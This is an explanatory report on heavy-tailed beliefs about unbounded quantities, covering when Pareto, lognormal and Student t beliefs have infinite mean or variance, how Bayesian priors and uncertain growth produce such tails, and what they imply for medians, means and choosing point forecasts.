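# Heavy-tailed beliefs about unbounded quantities and why infinite variance matters

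## Means, medians and variance when a quantity has no upper limit

Forecasters often have to estimate a quantity without knowing even its order of magnitude, such as how many people a new epidemic will kill or what next year's hurricanes will cost. They spread probability over a very wide range of values and may see no good place to cut it off. If the chance of very large values falls slowly enough, the belief is heavy-tailed, and some routine statistics, especially the variance, may not be finite. Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2020) argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that most standard statistics rests on theorems designed for better-behaved quantities, and that it must be adapted or abandoned elsewhere. Statisticians and forecasters dispute much of this, partly because people use the same words for different things.

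### Beliefs and data

A belief distribution is the set of probabilities that a forecaster gives to the possible values of one unknown quantity, whereas a distribution of data shows how often values of each size have occurred. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed a list of 72 historical epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people. Those 72 death tolls form a distribution of data, which anyone can check against the list. The toll of one new epidemic will have a single value, so the spread in a forecaster's belief distribution for it comes from the forecaster's uncertainty.

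A forecaster who knows nothing specific about the new epidemic may well use the historical distribution of epidemic sizes as their belief about its size. Someone who knows that the disease passes poorly between people should hold a much narrower distribution, and someone with no relevant record still has to believe something. The same mathematics applies to beliefs and data, but infinite variance in data is a property of the process that generates the sizes, whereas in a belief it depends on how fast one person's probabilities fall off at larger sizes.

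The survival function S(x) of an unknown quantity X is the probability that X exceeds x. The median is the value at which S(x) equals one half, so the forecaster thinks X is as likely to lie above it as below. The mean, or expected value, is the sum of the possible values, each multiplied by its probability. For a quantity that cannot be negative, the mean equals the area under the survival function. The variance is the mean of the squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.

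Multiplying every value above the median by a thousand leaves the median unchanged but greatly raises the mean. For quantities such as human height, the choice between them hardly matters because they nearly coincide. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, notes that the tallest man on record was 4.8 times the height of the shortest (272 cm against 57 cm), while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, make the same contrast using records. If the tallest person you have ever met was two metres tall, the next person to beat that record will not be four metres tall. But the costliest American hurricane before 2005, Andrew, did $41.5 billion of damage, and Katrina, the next to break the record, did $91 billion.

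### The Pareto distribution

The simplest distribution that behaves like the hurricanes takes its name from Vilfredo Pareto, the Italian economist who found that the richest fifth of the population controlled four-fifths of the property in Italy. It has a smallest possible value L, and above L its survival function is

S(x) = (L/x)^α

where α is the tail index. Each time x doubles, the chance of exceeding it shrinks by the same factor, 2^α, however large x already is. At α = 1 every doubling halves the chance; at α = 3 every doubling cuts it to an eighth. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail.

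The median follows at once, by setting S(x) to one half and solving:

median = L × 2^(1/α)

This is finite for every positive α. For the mean, take the area under the survival function. From 0 to L the function equals 1, which contributes L. Beyond L the area under (L/x)^α comes to L/(α − 1), as long as α is greater than 1. Adding the two gives

mean = αL/(α − 1)

As α comes down towards 1 the denominator goes to zero and the mean grows without limit; at 1 or below, the area under the curve is infinite. A similar calculation for the mean of X squared gives αL²/(α − 2), and subtracting the square of the mean leaves

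variance = αL² / ((α − 1)²(α − 2))

which is finite only when α is greater than 2. The general rule, as Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, state it, concerns moments: the nth moment is the expected value of X raised to the power n, and for a Pareto distribution it is infinite exactly when α is n or less.

This gives three ranges. The last column shows values that Newman estimated from data, converted to the tail index.

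| Tail index | Mean | Variance | Newman's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| α above 2 | finite | finite | copies sold of American bestsellers, 2.51 |
| α above 1, up to and including 2 | finite | infinite | populations of American cities, 1.30 |
| α of 1 or below | infinite | infinite | peak intensity of solar flares, 0.83 |

The estimates are only illustrations. Newman regards some of the power laws in the set as unconfirmed and notes that the bestseller figures span little more than a factor of ten. The conversion matters more, because a reader who misses it will think a tail much lighter than it is. Newman's α is the exponent of the density, the curve whose area over a range of values gives the probability of that range, and it is always one higher than the tail index. In Newman's notation, the variance is therefore finite only when α is above 3. Corral's α is the same quantity as the one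 used here, but Corral calls 1/α the "tail index", so a larger index in that paper means a heavier tail.

### What an infinite variance is

A Pareto belief about X can have infinite variance even though every possible value of X is finite and the chance of exceeding x goes to zero as x grows. The variance adds up squared distances, each weighted by its probability, and when α is 2 or less, that sum grows without limit as larger outcomes are included.

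Dividing the possible values into bands, from L to 2L, from 2L to 4L and so on, shows why the tail exponent α determines whether the mean and variance are finite. Each band holds 1/2^α as much probability as the one before. Its values are twice as large, so their squares are four times as large, and the band contributes 2^(2−α) times as much to the mean of X². At α = 3 that factor is one half, so the contributions have a finite total, as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … does. At α = 2 every band contributes the same amount, and at α = 1.5 each contributes about 41 per cent more than the last, so in both cases the total is infinite. For the mean of X the factor is 2^(1−α), because the values only double. At α = 1.5 that is about 0.71, so the mean is finite even though the variance is infinite.

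The table works this through for L = 1 and α = 1.5, counting only the outcomes up to a cut-off.

| Outcomes counted up to | Chance of anything larger | Sum for the mean | Sum for the mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 2.97 | 297 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 2.997 | 2,997 |

The sum for the mean approaches 3, while the sum for the mean square grows about tenfold at each step because of outcomes the forecaster thinks extremely improbable. Subtracting the square of the mean to get the variance removes only 9. A belief of this kind therefore has a finite expected value but an infinite standard deviation, the usual measure of how far off that value might be. Taleb notes that another measure of spread, the mean absolute deviation, is still finite in this range. It is the expected distance from the mean.

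Simple operations can produce a distribution with an infinite mean. Cooke and colleagues suggest drawing random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 on a computer and taking their reciprocals. The reciprocal exceeds x whenever the original number is below 1/x, which happens with probability 1/x, so the reciprocals follow a Pareto distribution with L = 1 and α = 1. The average of any finite number of draws is still finite. Newman explains that if one repeats the exercise many times, most of the averages will be modest, but occasionally one will be huge, with no limit on its size. The average of one run is therefore a poor guide to the average of the next.

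Models with infinite moments can be useful even if every quantity on Earth has a limit and so no real variance is infinite. In finance, where the total amount of money is finite, Chen and Wang argue that such models often fit the observations better over the range that matters. They add that cutting off the tail at some bound can produce results that vary or mislead. The effect of the chosen bound depends on α. In the table, moving the cut-off from ten thousand to a million barely changes the mean but multiplies the mean square by ten.

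### The normal and the lognormal

The normal distribution has no upper limit either, but all its moments are finite because its tail falls so fast. Taleb gives the chance of exceeding the mean by more than three standard deviations as 0.00135, and by more than six as about one in a billion, so doubling the distance cuts the probability by a factor of more than a million. For a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, doubling a value cuts the probability of exceeding it by a factor of only 2.8, at every scale. Whether an unbounded quantity has finite moments therefore depends on how fast its tail falls.

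The lognormal is an intermediate case. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a normal distribution, which suits a forecaster who thinks in orders of magnitude ("probably about ten thousand, give or take a factor of ten"). If the natural logarithm has standard deviation σ, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. At σ = 2, the mean is about 7.4 times the median, and the standard deviation is more than seven times the mean, yet every moment is finite. A distribution can therefore have a mean far above its median without having infinite variance, if it is skewed enough toward high values.

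With a large σ the lognormal is also hard to tell from a Pareto. Corral describes it as a kind of power law whose exponent rises very slowly as x grows. This follows from the formula for its density, which gives a local value of α at x of ln(x/median)/σ². With σ = 2, α does not reach 2 until x is about 3,000 times the median, and only about one draw in 30,000 is larger than that. Below that point the density falls as slowly as it would in a distribution with infinite variance. Someone with a few hundred observations would probably never see the part of the tail that keeps the variance finite.

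### Which tails count as heavy

Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, warn that five people from different fields will probably give five different definitions of "heavy-tailed". Their own definition uses the exponential distribution, in which each fixed increase in x cuts the chance of exceeding x by the same factor. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its survival function eventually becomes larger than that of every exponential distribution, however slowly that exponential falls. Equivalently, the expected value of e^(sX) is infinite for every positive s. The Pareto and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed by this definition, but the normal is not. *Economic Networks* (2022) uses the same definition and shows that any distribution with an infinite moment is heavy-tailed, but that a heavy-tailed distribution can have all its moments finite, as the lognormal does.

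Other writers define "heavy-tailed" differently. *Independent Approximates enable closed-form estimation of heavy-tailed distributions* (2020) restricts the term to distributions with a limited number of finite moments, which excludes the lognormal. Older texts apply it to any distribution with higher kurtosis, a measure based on the fourth power of distances from the mean, than the normal, which includes even the exponential. "Fat-tailed" is used even less consistently. Corral uses it for tails that approach a power law at large values, and notes that every fat-tailed distribution is subexponential, every subexponential one is long-tailed, and every long-tailed one is heavy-tailed, but that none of the reverse statements hold. (A subexponential distribution is one in which a very large total of independent draws is almost always due to a single draw.) Taleb avoids "heavy" and uses "fat"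 for extreme cases as well as for power laws.

The rankings can even conflict. Cooke and colleagues propose an "obesity index", the chance that, of four independent draws, the sum of the largest and smallest exceeds the sum of the middle two. On that index, one Weibull distribution, whose moments are all finite, ranks as heavier-tailed than a Pareto distribution with α = 1, whose mean is infinite. This report uses "heavy-tailed" in the broad sense of Nair and colleagues, which includes the lognormal, so claims that depend on an infinite variance or an infinite mean need to be labelled.

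### A worked example

The calculations that follow use one example. A forecaster is certain that some count is at least 1,000 and gives it a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, so the probability that it exceeds x is (1,000/x)^1.5. A Pareto distribution is continuous and a count is a whole number, but the effect of rounding is negligible above 1,000. Scaling the second table up by 1,000 gives a mean of 3,000, a median of about 1,587 and an infinite variance.

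The value 1.5 is a convenient choice, but a reasonable one. Newman puts most power laws found in nature between 1 and 2 on the scale used here, and 1.5 is the middle of that range. After conversion, it is also the value Newman uses to generate a million artificial observations as a demonstration. The belief has no upper limit, so if the count is of people, it leaves out the forecaster's knowledge that the count cannot exceed the world's population.

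## How a forecaster comes to hold a belief with infinite variance

The worked example assumed a Pareto belief with α = 1.5. Forecasters with little evidence often reach beliefs of this kind through ordinary probability, without assuming a power law. Typically they know what sort of process they face but not its scale. They may know that an event has a fixed chance of happening each year but not what that chance is, or that measurements scatter by a fixed amount but not how much. If they knew the scale, very large values would be extremely improbable. Because they don't, they must average over every scale the process might have, and a few improbable scales account for almost all the probability of very large outcomes.

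The averaging starts from a prior, the probabilities the forecaster gives to the possible scales before seeing the data. Following Bayes's rule, the forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each scale by its likelihood, which is the probability of the data if that scale were the true one. The products, rescaled to sum to 1, are the posterior.

### Waiting for an event of unknown chance

Suppose an event happens in each trial with the same chance p, and the forecaster has not yet seen any trials. If p were known, the chance of waiting more than n trials would be (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially. A forecaster who finds every p between 0 and 1 equally plausible has to average over them:

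chance of waiting more than n trials = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

If a forecaster considers every success probability p between 0 and 1 equally likely, the wait for the first success in a series of independent trials has a power-law tail with α = 1, so the expected wait is infinite. The chance of waiting more than 99 trials is 1 in 100, and the chance of waiting more than 9,999 is 1 in 10,000. For a known p the mean wait is 1/p, which here is the reciprocal of a uniform random number, as in the exercise from Cooke and colleagues. Values of p below one in a thousand have a combined probability of one in a thousand, but they produce nearly all the waits longer than 10,000 trials.

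Successes make small values of p less plausible. The likelihood of s successes contains the factor p^s, which is tiny when p is near zero, so the chance of waiting more than n further trials falls as 1/n^(s+1), giving a tail index of s + 1. After one success in one trial, that chance is 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)). The expected wait is two trials, but the variance is infinite until a second success makes it finite.

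Failures increase the scale of the distribution without changing α. After 99 failures and no success, the chance of waiting more than n further trials is 100/(100 + n), so the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the wait will last more than another 100 trials.

The heavy tail disappears if the forecaster replaces the unknown chance p with a single estimate. The most common estimate, maximum likelihood, is the observed proportion of successes, which is 1 after an unbroken run of them. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) objects that this amounts to certain knowledge from finite experience. Pierre-Simon Laplace's estimate, (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials, comes from the uniform prior and always stays below 1 because it allows for doubt about p. It is the right probability for the next trial, but using it as the true chance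 over many trials gives badly wrong answers. After 99 failures and no successes, the estimate is 1/101, and treating that as the true chance makes the probability of 1,000 more failures about 1 in 21,000. Averaging over p gives 1 in 11.

Events such as earthquakes have no separate trials, only an average rate λ. Suppose the forecaster has seen n of them in D years and starts from a prior proportional to 1/λ, which gives equal weight to every factor of ten in the rate. The likelihood is proportional to λ^n e^(−λD), and averaging the chance of a quiet period, e^(−λT), over the posterior gives

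chance of waiting more than T years = (1 + T/D)^(−n)

Here the tail index is the number of events seen. Two events in 50 years imply a median wait of about 21 years for the next one, a mean of 50 years, a 1 in 100 chance of waiting more than 450 years, and an infinite variance.

### Inferring a total from serial numbers

In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated how many tanks Germany was building from the serial numbers on captured ones. In the textbook version, the tanks are numbered 1 to N, each is equally likely to be captured, and the forecaster must estimate N from k captured numbers, the largest of which is m.

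Any total below m is impossible. For any other total N, the chance of capturing that particular set of k tanks is one divided by the number of ways to choose k from N, so it shrinks as 1/N^k for large N. A flat prior treats every total as equally plausible, however large, so the posterior probability of exactly N shrinks at the same rate. The probability that the total exceeds N is the sum of the posterior probabilities beyond N, so it falls as 1/N^(k−1). Two serial numbers therefore give α = 1 and an infinite mean, and three give a finite mean but an infinite variance. A single serial number gives no usable belief, because the probabilities add up to infinity.

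Take three numbers with 60 as the largest. The posterior probability of N is proportional to 1/(N(N − 1)(N − 2)), and summing the terms beyond x gives

chance that the total exceeds x = (59 × 58)/(x(x − 1)), for x of 59 or more

The chance that the total exceeds x is just over one half at x = 83 and just under it at x = 84, so the median is 84. The mean of a whole number that cannot be negative is the sum of its chances of exceeding 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first 60 of these chances equal 1 and the rest add up to 58, so the mean is 118. The forecaster gives the true total only about one chance in four of exceeding the mean. The variance is infinite because the mean square is a sum over all possible totals, which have no upper limit, and each doubling of the largest total included adds roughly 4,700.

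If the forecaster is sure that Germany could not have built more than a million tanks, the standard deviation becomes about 230. Lowering the ceiling to 1,000 reduces the standard deviation to about 85 but the mean only from 118 to 112. Using a prior proportional to 1/N instead, which gives equal weight to each factor of ten, raises α from 2 to 3. The same three captured tanks then give a median of 75, a mean of about 89 and a standard deviation of about 51.

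### Gott's rule for how long a thing will last

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that his visit came at no special moment, so the fraction of the Wall's life already past was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This fraction had a 50% chance of being between a quarter and three quarters, which meant the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

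If the fraction already past is u, the total life is 8/u years, and the chance that it exceeds x years is 8/x. The total life therefore has a Pareto distribution with L = 8 and α = 1, whose median is 16 years and whose mean is infinite.

Gott's argument implicitly uses a prior, though it seems to need none. It matches the serial-number problem with one captured tank, with the Wall's age in place of the serial number. A flat prior gave no valid probability distribution in that problem. A prior proportional to 1/N gives exactly Gott's answer, so anyone who uses his rule is in effect assuming, before seeing the Wall's age, that a total life of 10 to 100 years is as likely as one of 100 to 1,000. That assumption may be tolerable for a wall, but the rule gives a 90-year-old person an even chance of reaching 180 because it ignores what the forecaster knows about human lifespans.

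### How much the prior decides

In these problems, each observation, whether an event in a span of time or a serial number, adds one to α, and the prior sets its starting value. The table compares three priors that a forecaster might choose to express ignorance. "Size" means the mean wait or the total number of tanks, and "rate" means its reciprocal.

| Observations | Equal weight to every size | Equal weight to every factor of ten | Equal weight to every rate |
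|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no usable belief | α = 1, infinite mean | α = 2, infinite variance |
| 2 | α = 1, infinite mean | α = 2, infinite variance | α = 3, finite variance |
| 3 | α = 2, infinite variance | α = 3, finite variance | α = 4, finite variance |

A forecaster who treats all rates as equally likely does not treat all mean waits as equally likely, because half of the rates between 0 and 1 per year correspond to mean waits of one to two years, and the other half to all longer waits. Changing units does not help to choose between the three priors, because each gives the same forecast in days as in years. With two or three observations, whether the variance is infinite can therefore depend on which quantity the forecaster claims to know nothing about.

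Taleb (2026), in *Maximum Ignorance Probability and Rare Events*, shows that the effect of a fixed prior does not vanish as the number of trials grows if the number of events stays the same. For example, if an event has never happened in n trials, Laplace's estimate of its chance is 1/(n + 2), while the estimate from a prior due to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, is 0.5/(n + 1). The first is about twice the second whether n is a hundred or a hundred million. For waiting times, the Jeffreys prior gives a tail index of s + ½, where s is the number of successes. As with the uniform prior, the variance is infinite after one success and finite after two, but before any success the Jeffreys prior gives a heavier tail.

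Taleb proposes an estimator that needs no prior information. It sets the chance of an event so that seeing the observed number of events or fewer has a chosen probability, as *Some thoughts about an estimator by Taleb* explains for an earlier version. Taleb chooses one half, which makes it as uncertain as possible whether a count will be above the observed number. For no events in 100 trials, the estimate is 0.0069, between the Jeffreys figure of 0.0050 and Laplace's 0.0098. It is a reasonable estimate of the chance of an event on the next trial, but like Laplace's, it would make long waits look far too improbable if the forecaster treated it as the known chance.

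Whether the variance is infinite depends on how much probability the prior gives to rates near zero, where a handful of events is too few to distinguish one rate from another. If a forecaster has good reason to rule out any rate below one in 10,000, all the moments of their belief about waiting times are finite, because the chance of waiting more than n periods falls at least as fast as 0.9999^n.

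### Measurements with an unknown spread

The normal distribution has one of the thinnest tails in common use, but a forecaster who has to learn its standard deviation σ from a few measurements will not hold a normal belief about the next one. When σ is very large, the density of each measurement is roughly proportional to 1/σ, so the likelihood of n measurements falls only as 1/σ^n. If the mean is also unknown, the range of plausible means widens in proportion to σ, and integrating over them leaves a likelihood that falls as 1/σ^(n−1). With a prior proportional to 1/σ, the posterior probability that σ exceeds a large value s then falls as 1/s^(n−1).

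The distribution for the next measurement has the same tail. It is a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of measurements so far, and its tail index equals the degrees of freedom. With two measurements the mean is undefined, with three the variance is infinite, and with four or more the variance is finite.

Suppose the three measurements are 9, 10 and 11, so the average is 10 and the sample standard deviation is 1. If the forecaster knew these were the true mean and standard deviation, the chance of a next measurement above 20 would be about 1 in 10^23. If both are unknown, the chance is about 1 in 150. Still with both unknown, the chance of a measurement above 110, which is ten times as far from the average, is about 1 in 15,000. This is a hundredfold drop, as α = 2 implies.

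Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, treats a more general case, with a known mean and a prior proportional to 1/σ^k. The density of the next observation then falls as a power law with exponent n + k, so the tail index is n + k − 1. (Weitzman gives the degrees of freedom as n + k, which is one too many.) Weitzman argues, using a result credited to Michael Schwarz, that the power-law tail appears even if the original distribution is not normal, and even if it would have a hard limit if the forecaster knew σ. Weitzman's purpose was to show that such tails can dominate the economics of climate policy.

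The forecaster chooses k, and a larger k makes a large spread less plausible from the start. The variance is finite only if n + k exceeds 3. Removing the power law altogether requires a much stronger assumption, that the prior falls faster than any power of 1/σ as σ grows. Weitzman accepts that such priors exist but replies that the answer will then depend heavily on their parameters, which the forecaster has to pretend to know.

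Cohen (2018), in *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks*, meets the same difficulty without using a prior. Cohen takes the worst expected value over every candidate normal distribution, after subtracting a penalty for how badly each one fits the data. A larger variance allows the true mean to lie further from the sample average. The resulting gain grows in proportion to the variance, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm, so the worst case is infinite for any finite number of measurements. One of Cohen's remedies adds a prior on the variance that falls quickly enough as the variance grows.

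The variance of the next measurement itself, though, is infinite only when the sample is very small. Taleb (2011) points out in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* that the tails thin rapidly as the sample grows, and 30 measurements already give α = 29.

### Uncertain growth

An outbreak that starts with X₀ cases and grows at a constant rate r for a time t reaches X₀e^(rt). Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, observe that if r follows an exponential distribution, the size follows a power law. To see why, let g be the mean of rt. The size exceeds x when rt exceeds ln(x/X₀), and the exponential distribution gives this the probability

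e^(−ln(x/X₀)/g) = (X₀/x)^(1/g)

This is a Pareto distribution with minimum X₀ and α = 1/g. Its variance is infinite once g reaches ½, and its mean is infinite once g reaches 1. If the forecaster's belief about the daily growth rate is exponential with a mean of 10 per cent, the variance of the forecast becomes infinite at five days and the mean at ten. The worked example has X₀ = 1,000 cases and g = ⅔. Growth at a known rate for an exponentially distributed time also gives a Pareto distribution.

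Taleb and colleagues drew a million values of r from an exponential distribution with mean 2 and computed e^r for each. The distribution of e^r has a tail index of ½, so even its mean is infinite. The kurtosis was 9 for r and a million for e^r. A million is about the highest kurtosis that a million draws can produce, and it means that a single draw outweighed all the others.

This derivation requires r to have a heavy enough tail. If r is normally distributed, the size is lognormal and all its moments are finite, and if r has a firm upper limit, so does the size. The forecaster has to believe that each further e-fold of growth lowers the probability by the same factor, however much growth there has already been. For an epidemic, this cannot hold indefinitely, because it runs out of people to infect.

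The forecaster may get a still heavier tail by assuming that total log growth is normal and estimating its mean and spread from past cases. The prediction for log growth is then a Student t, so the chance of exceeding a size x falls as a power of ln x, which is slower than any power of x. After three past cases, growth by a factor of a trillion is only about four times less likely than growth by a factor of a million. The mean size is infinite for any finite number of past cases, although with many cases the outcomes that make it infinite become extremely improbable.

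Schwarz proved a general theorem of this kind in a 1999 Stanford doctoral dissertation, *Decision Making Under Extreme Uncertainty*. Vansteenberghe's lecture notes, *Quantitative methods in finance* (2026), reproduce the theorem. It covers beliefs about a positive quantity that stay the same both when the units change and when the quantity is raised to a power. Such beliefs have no finite moments, however many observations the forecaster has, even if all the moments of every candidate distribution are finite.

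The theorem requires beliefs to be invariant to powers as well as units, so that the side of a cube and its volume are interchangeable. Invariance to units is not enough, though people sometimes describe this as a result about scale-invariant beliefs. The waiting-time formula (1 + T/D)^(−n), for example, does not depend on units, and all its moments below the nth are finite. Invariance to powers may suit someone who has no idea what the numbers measure, but a forecaster who knows that they are deaths or dollars has less reason to accept it. Schwarz also notes, in a passage that Vansteenberghe quotes, that studies of outliers can neither support nor refute the theorem, since it concerns beliefs. Evidence would have to come from behavior, such as the prices people pay for options that pay out only after extreme market moves.

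### Errors about errors

Taleb argues that a forecaster can arrive at infinite variance without using any data. The forecaster holds a normal belief with standard deviation σ, but σ is itself an estimate and must have some error. In the simplest version, the true figure is equally likely to be σ(1 + a) or σ(1 − a). With Taleb's values of σ = 1.5 and a = 1/5, it is either 1.8 or 1.2. This uncertainty raises the chance of a value more than 6 above the mean about sevenfold, from 3 in 100,000 to 21 in 100,000, because the larger spread adds far more to the tail than the smaller one takes away. This step is sound and matters in practice.

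The error rate a is also an estimate, so it has an error too, and so on. Each layer multiplies σ by another factor of 1 + a or 1 − a, so it multiplies the variance by the average of their squares, 1 + a². After N layers with the same a, the variance is σ²(1 + a²)^N, which grows without limit as N increases. In the 2020 book, Taleb says that even an error rate of 0.001 per cent is enough, and concludes that forecasters must use power laws, or at least distributions without a finite variance, whatever past data look like.

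The variance grows slowly at realistic depths. With an error rate a of 10 per cent, 50 layers raise the variance by 64 per cent, or the standard deviation by 28 per cent. With a at 0.001 per cent, it takes about seven billion layers to double the variance. The conclusion that the variance is infinite depends on an endless regress in which the error rate never improves.

If the error rates differ from layer to layer, the variance is multiplied by (1 + a₁²)(1 + a₂²)(1 + a₃²)…, which is finite exactly when the sum of the squared error rates is finite. For example, if the first error is 50 per cent and each later one is half the one before, the final variance is 36 per cent higher than the original. Taleb says that errors which decrease proportionally leave the variance finite. This is true of errors that halve in this way, but not of every decreasing sequence. If each error is 10 per cent divided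 by the square root of the layer's number, the errors shrink to zero but the variance still grows without limit, although it would take about 10^30 layers to double.

In this model, constant errors never produce a belief with infinite variance, because the variance grows with each layer but is finite at every finite depth. The limit doesn't have infinite variance either. One upward and one downward error together multiply σ by (1 + a)(1 − a) = 1 − a², which is less than 1. Most paths through the layers have about as many upward errors as downward ones, so the typical σ shrinks while the average of σ² grows without bound. With a at 10 per cent, after 1,000 layers the median σ is below 1 per cent of its starting value and the variance is about 21,000 times larger. The belief is then a spike at the mean with a tiny chance of an enormous spread. As more layers are added, the probability of the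 spike approaches 1, and in the limit the forecaster is certain of the mean. The Student t does have infinite variance after three measurements, because the posterior for σ itself has a power-law tail.

Taleb accepts stopping the regress if the forecaster declares the stopping point as an a priori belief rather than a finding. The rate at which errors shrink is also an a priori belief, and so is the assumption that they do not shrink.

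## What an infinite-variance belief says about expected and typical values

A belief with infinite variance can still have a finite median and mean. In the worked example, the count is at least 1,000 and α is 1.5, so the median is 1,587 and the mean is 3,000. The chance of exceeding the mean is (1,000/3,000)^1.5, or about 19 per cent, so the forecaster gives about 81 per cent probability to a count below the expected value.

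For any Pareto belief with tail index α and a finite mean, the chance of exceeding that mean is ((α − 1)/α)^α. This is 25 per cent at α = 2 and falls towards zero as α approaches 1. Taleb says that 92 per cent of observations lie below the mean in the power law behind the 80/20 rule, which matches the formula at α = 1.12. He also gives 98 per cent for "a Pareto distribution" without naming an index, but that figure requires an extreme α of about 1.02.

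The mean is so far above the median because a small part of the probability supplies much of it. In the example, outcomes above x supply a share (1,000/x)^0.5 of the expected value. Above 4,000 the share is one half, and the chance of exceeding 4,000 is one in eight, so half of the expected value comes from 12.5 per cent of the probability. Newman derives the general relation for wealth. In the notation used here, the most extreme fraction P of outcomes supplies

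share of the expected value = P^((α − 1)/α)

At α = 1.5 the exponent is one third, so the largest 1 per cent of outcomes account for about 22 per cent of the mean.

### Learning that the count exceeds some value

Suppose the forecaster now learns that the count is above 10,000, and nothing else. The new chance of exceeding x is the old one divided by the old chance of exceeding 10,000:

(1,000/x)^1.5 ÷ (1,000/10,000)^1.5 = (10,000/x)^1.5

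Learning that the quantity exceeds 10,000 leaves the forecaster with a Pareto belief that has the same α and a minimum of 10,000, so the mean rises to 30,000 and the median to 15,874. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) gives the general rule that the average above a threshold u is αu/(α − 1), whatever the original minimum was. The expected excess over the threshold is therefore u/(α − 1). With the example's α of 1.5, this is twice the threshold, so the forecaster expects another 20,000 above a threshold of 10,000 and another two million above a threshold of one million.

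This revision follows from ordinary conditional probability, though it may look like an overreaction. The forecaster gave a 3.2 per cent chance to a count above 10,000. News that the count was below 10,000 would have lowered the mean from 3,000 to about 2,120. The two possible new means, weighted by their probabilities, average to the original 3,000.

When the quantity is a lifetime, this pattern is Lindy's law, under which the longer a thing has lasted, the longer it should go on lasting. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of technology on other worlds might persist, derives the converse, that if the expected remaining life is always *a* times the current age, the lifetimes must follow a power law with tail index 1 + 1/*a*. The variance is therefore infinite whenever *a* is at least 1, meaning that the expected remaining life is at least as long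 as the current age.

The rescaling comes from the power law and does not need infinite variance. At α = 3 the variance is finite, and a lower bound still rescales the whole belief, with a mean 1.5 times the bound. Normal and lognormal beliefs do not rescale this way. For a normal distribution, values more than four standard deviations above the mean average only about 4.2 standard deviations above it. A lognormal with σ = 2 responds more strongly than the worked example to a low bound and less strongly to a high one. Its mean is 4.7 times the bound when the bound is ten times the median, but only twice the bound when the bound is a thousand times the median, and the multiple keeps falling towards 1 as the bound rises.

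The calculation also assumes that the forecaster has learned only the bound. If a death toll has passed 10,000 but daily deaths are falling fast, the decline matters at least as much as the toll. The multiple of three also cannot hold when the bound is close to the largest possible value.

### What needs infinite variance and what needs only skewness

Taleb and colleagues use a lognormal distribution to illustrate the trouble with forecasting an average. In their example, 85 per cent of outcomes fall below the mean and half fall below 13 per cent of the mean. Those figures imply a σ of about 2, and all the distribution's moments are finite. They note that the Pareto is worse, which is true on some measures, but the table shows that infinite variance is a poor guide to which belief is more lopsided.

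| Belief | Variance | Mean divided by median | Probability below the mean | Most extreme outcomes that supply half the mean | Share of the mean from the top one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | infinite | 5.9 | 93% | 1 in 2,048 | 28% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | infinite | 1.9 | 81% | 1 in 8 | 1% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | finite | 1.2 | 70% | 1 in 2.8 | 0.01% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | finite | 7.4 | 84% | 1 in 44 | 0.3% |

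The lognormal has the widest gap between mean and median of the four, and its expected value depends on rarer outcomes than the worked example's does. The Pareto rows also show no jump as α passes 2. A belief can even gain infinite variance with almost no change in its mean or median. If a belief is normal except for a one-in-a-billion chance that the value comes from the worked example instead, its variance is infinite, but its mean differs from the normal's by only a few millionths.

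When the variance is infinite, the standard deviation cannot measure spread, but other measures still can. In the worked example the expected distance from the mean is about 2,310. Half of the probability lies between 1,211 and 2,520, and 90 per cent lies between 1,035 and 7,368. A forecaster who thinks in ratios can use the standard deviation of the count's natural logarithm, which is 1/α, or 0.67. Taleb calls the standard deviation unusable even where every moment exists. The lognormal in the table gives this view some support, since 98 per cent of its probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, against 68 per cent for a normal distribution. Its standard deviation is finite and correct, but would badly mislead a reader who pictured a bell curve.

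Infinite variance also makes the expected squared error of every point forecast infinite, which matters because people usually report a mean to minimize that error.

### Choosing a single number

Taleb and colleagues hold that forecasting a single number for a fat-tailed quantity violates both common sense and probability theory. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that the "best forecast" of any quantity means little until someone specifies either the penalty for error or which feature of the belief to report.

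Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset's value. One forecaster knew the process and forecast the true expected value each day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The pessimist's average absolute error was 0.96, slightly lower than the informed forecaster's 0.97. When each error was divided by the forecast, the optimist's average was 0.87, lower than the informed forecaster's 0.97. Skewness was enough to produce these results, since the value, given the day's volatility, was the square of a normally distributed number and all its moments were finite.

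The next table applies Gneiting's rules to the worked example, with a penalty on logarithms added.

| Penalty | Best forecast | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Error divided by the true count | median after weighting each outcome by 1/size | 1,320 |
| Absolute error | median | 1,587 |
| Squared error in the logarithm | geometric mean | 1,948 |
| Squared error | mean | 3,000 |
| Error divided by the forecast | median after weighting each outcome by its size | 4,000 |

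The first penalty, percentage error, is common in business. In three of the four surveys that Gneiting summarises, between 44 and 52 per cent of respondents used it. It favours low forecasts because a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100 per cent, while one that is too high has no such limit. Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the actual value favours high forecasts.

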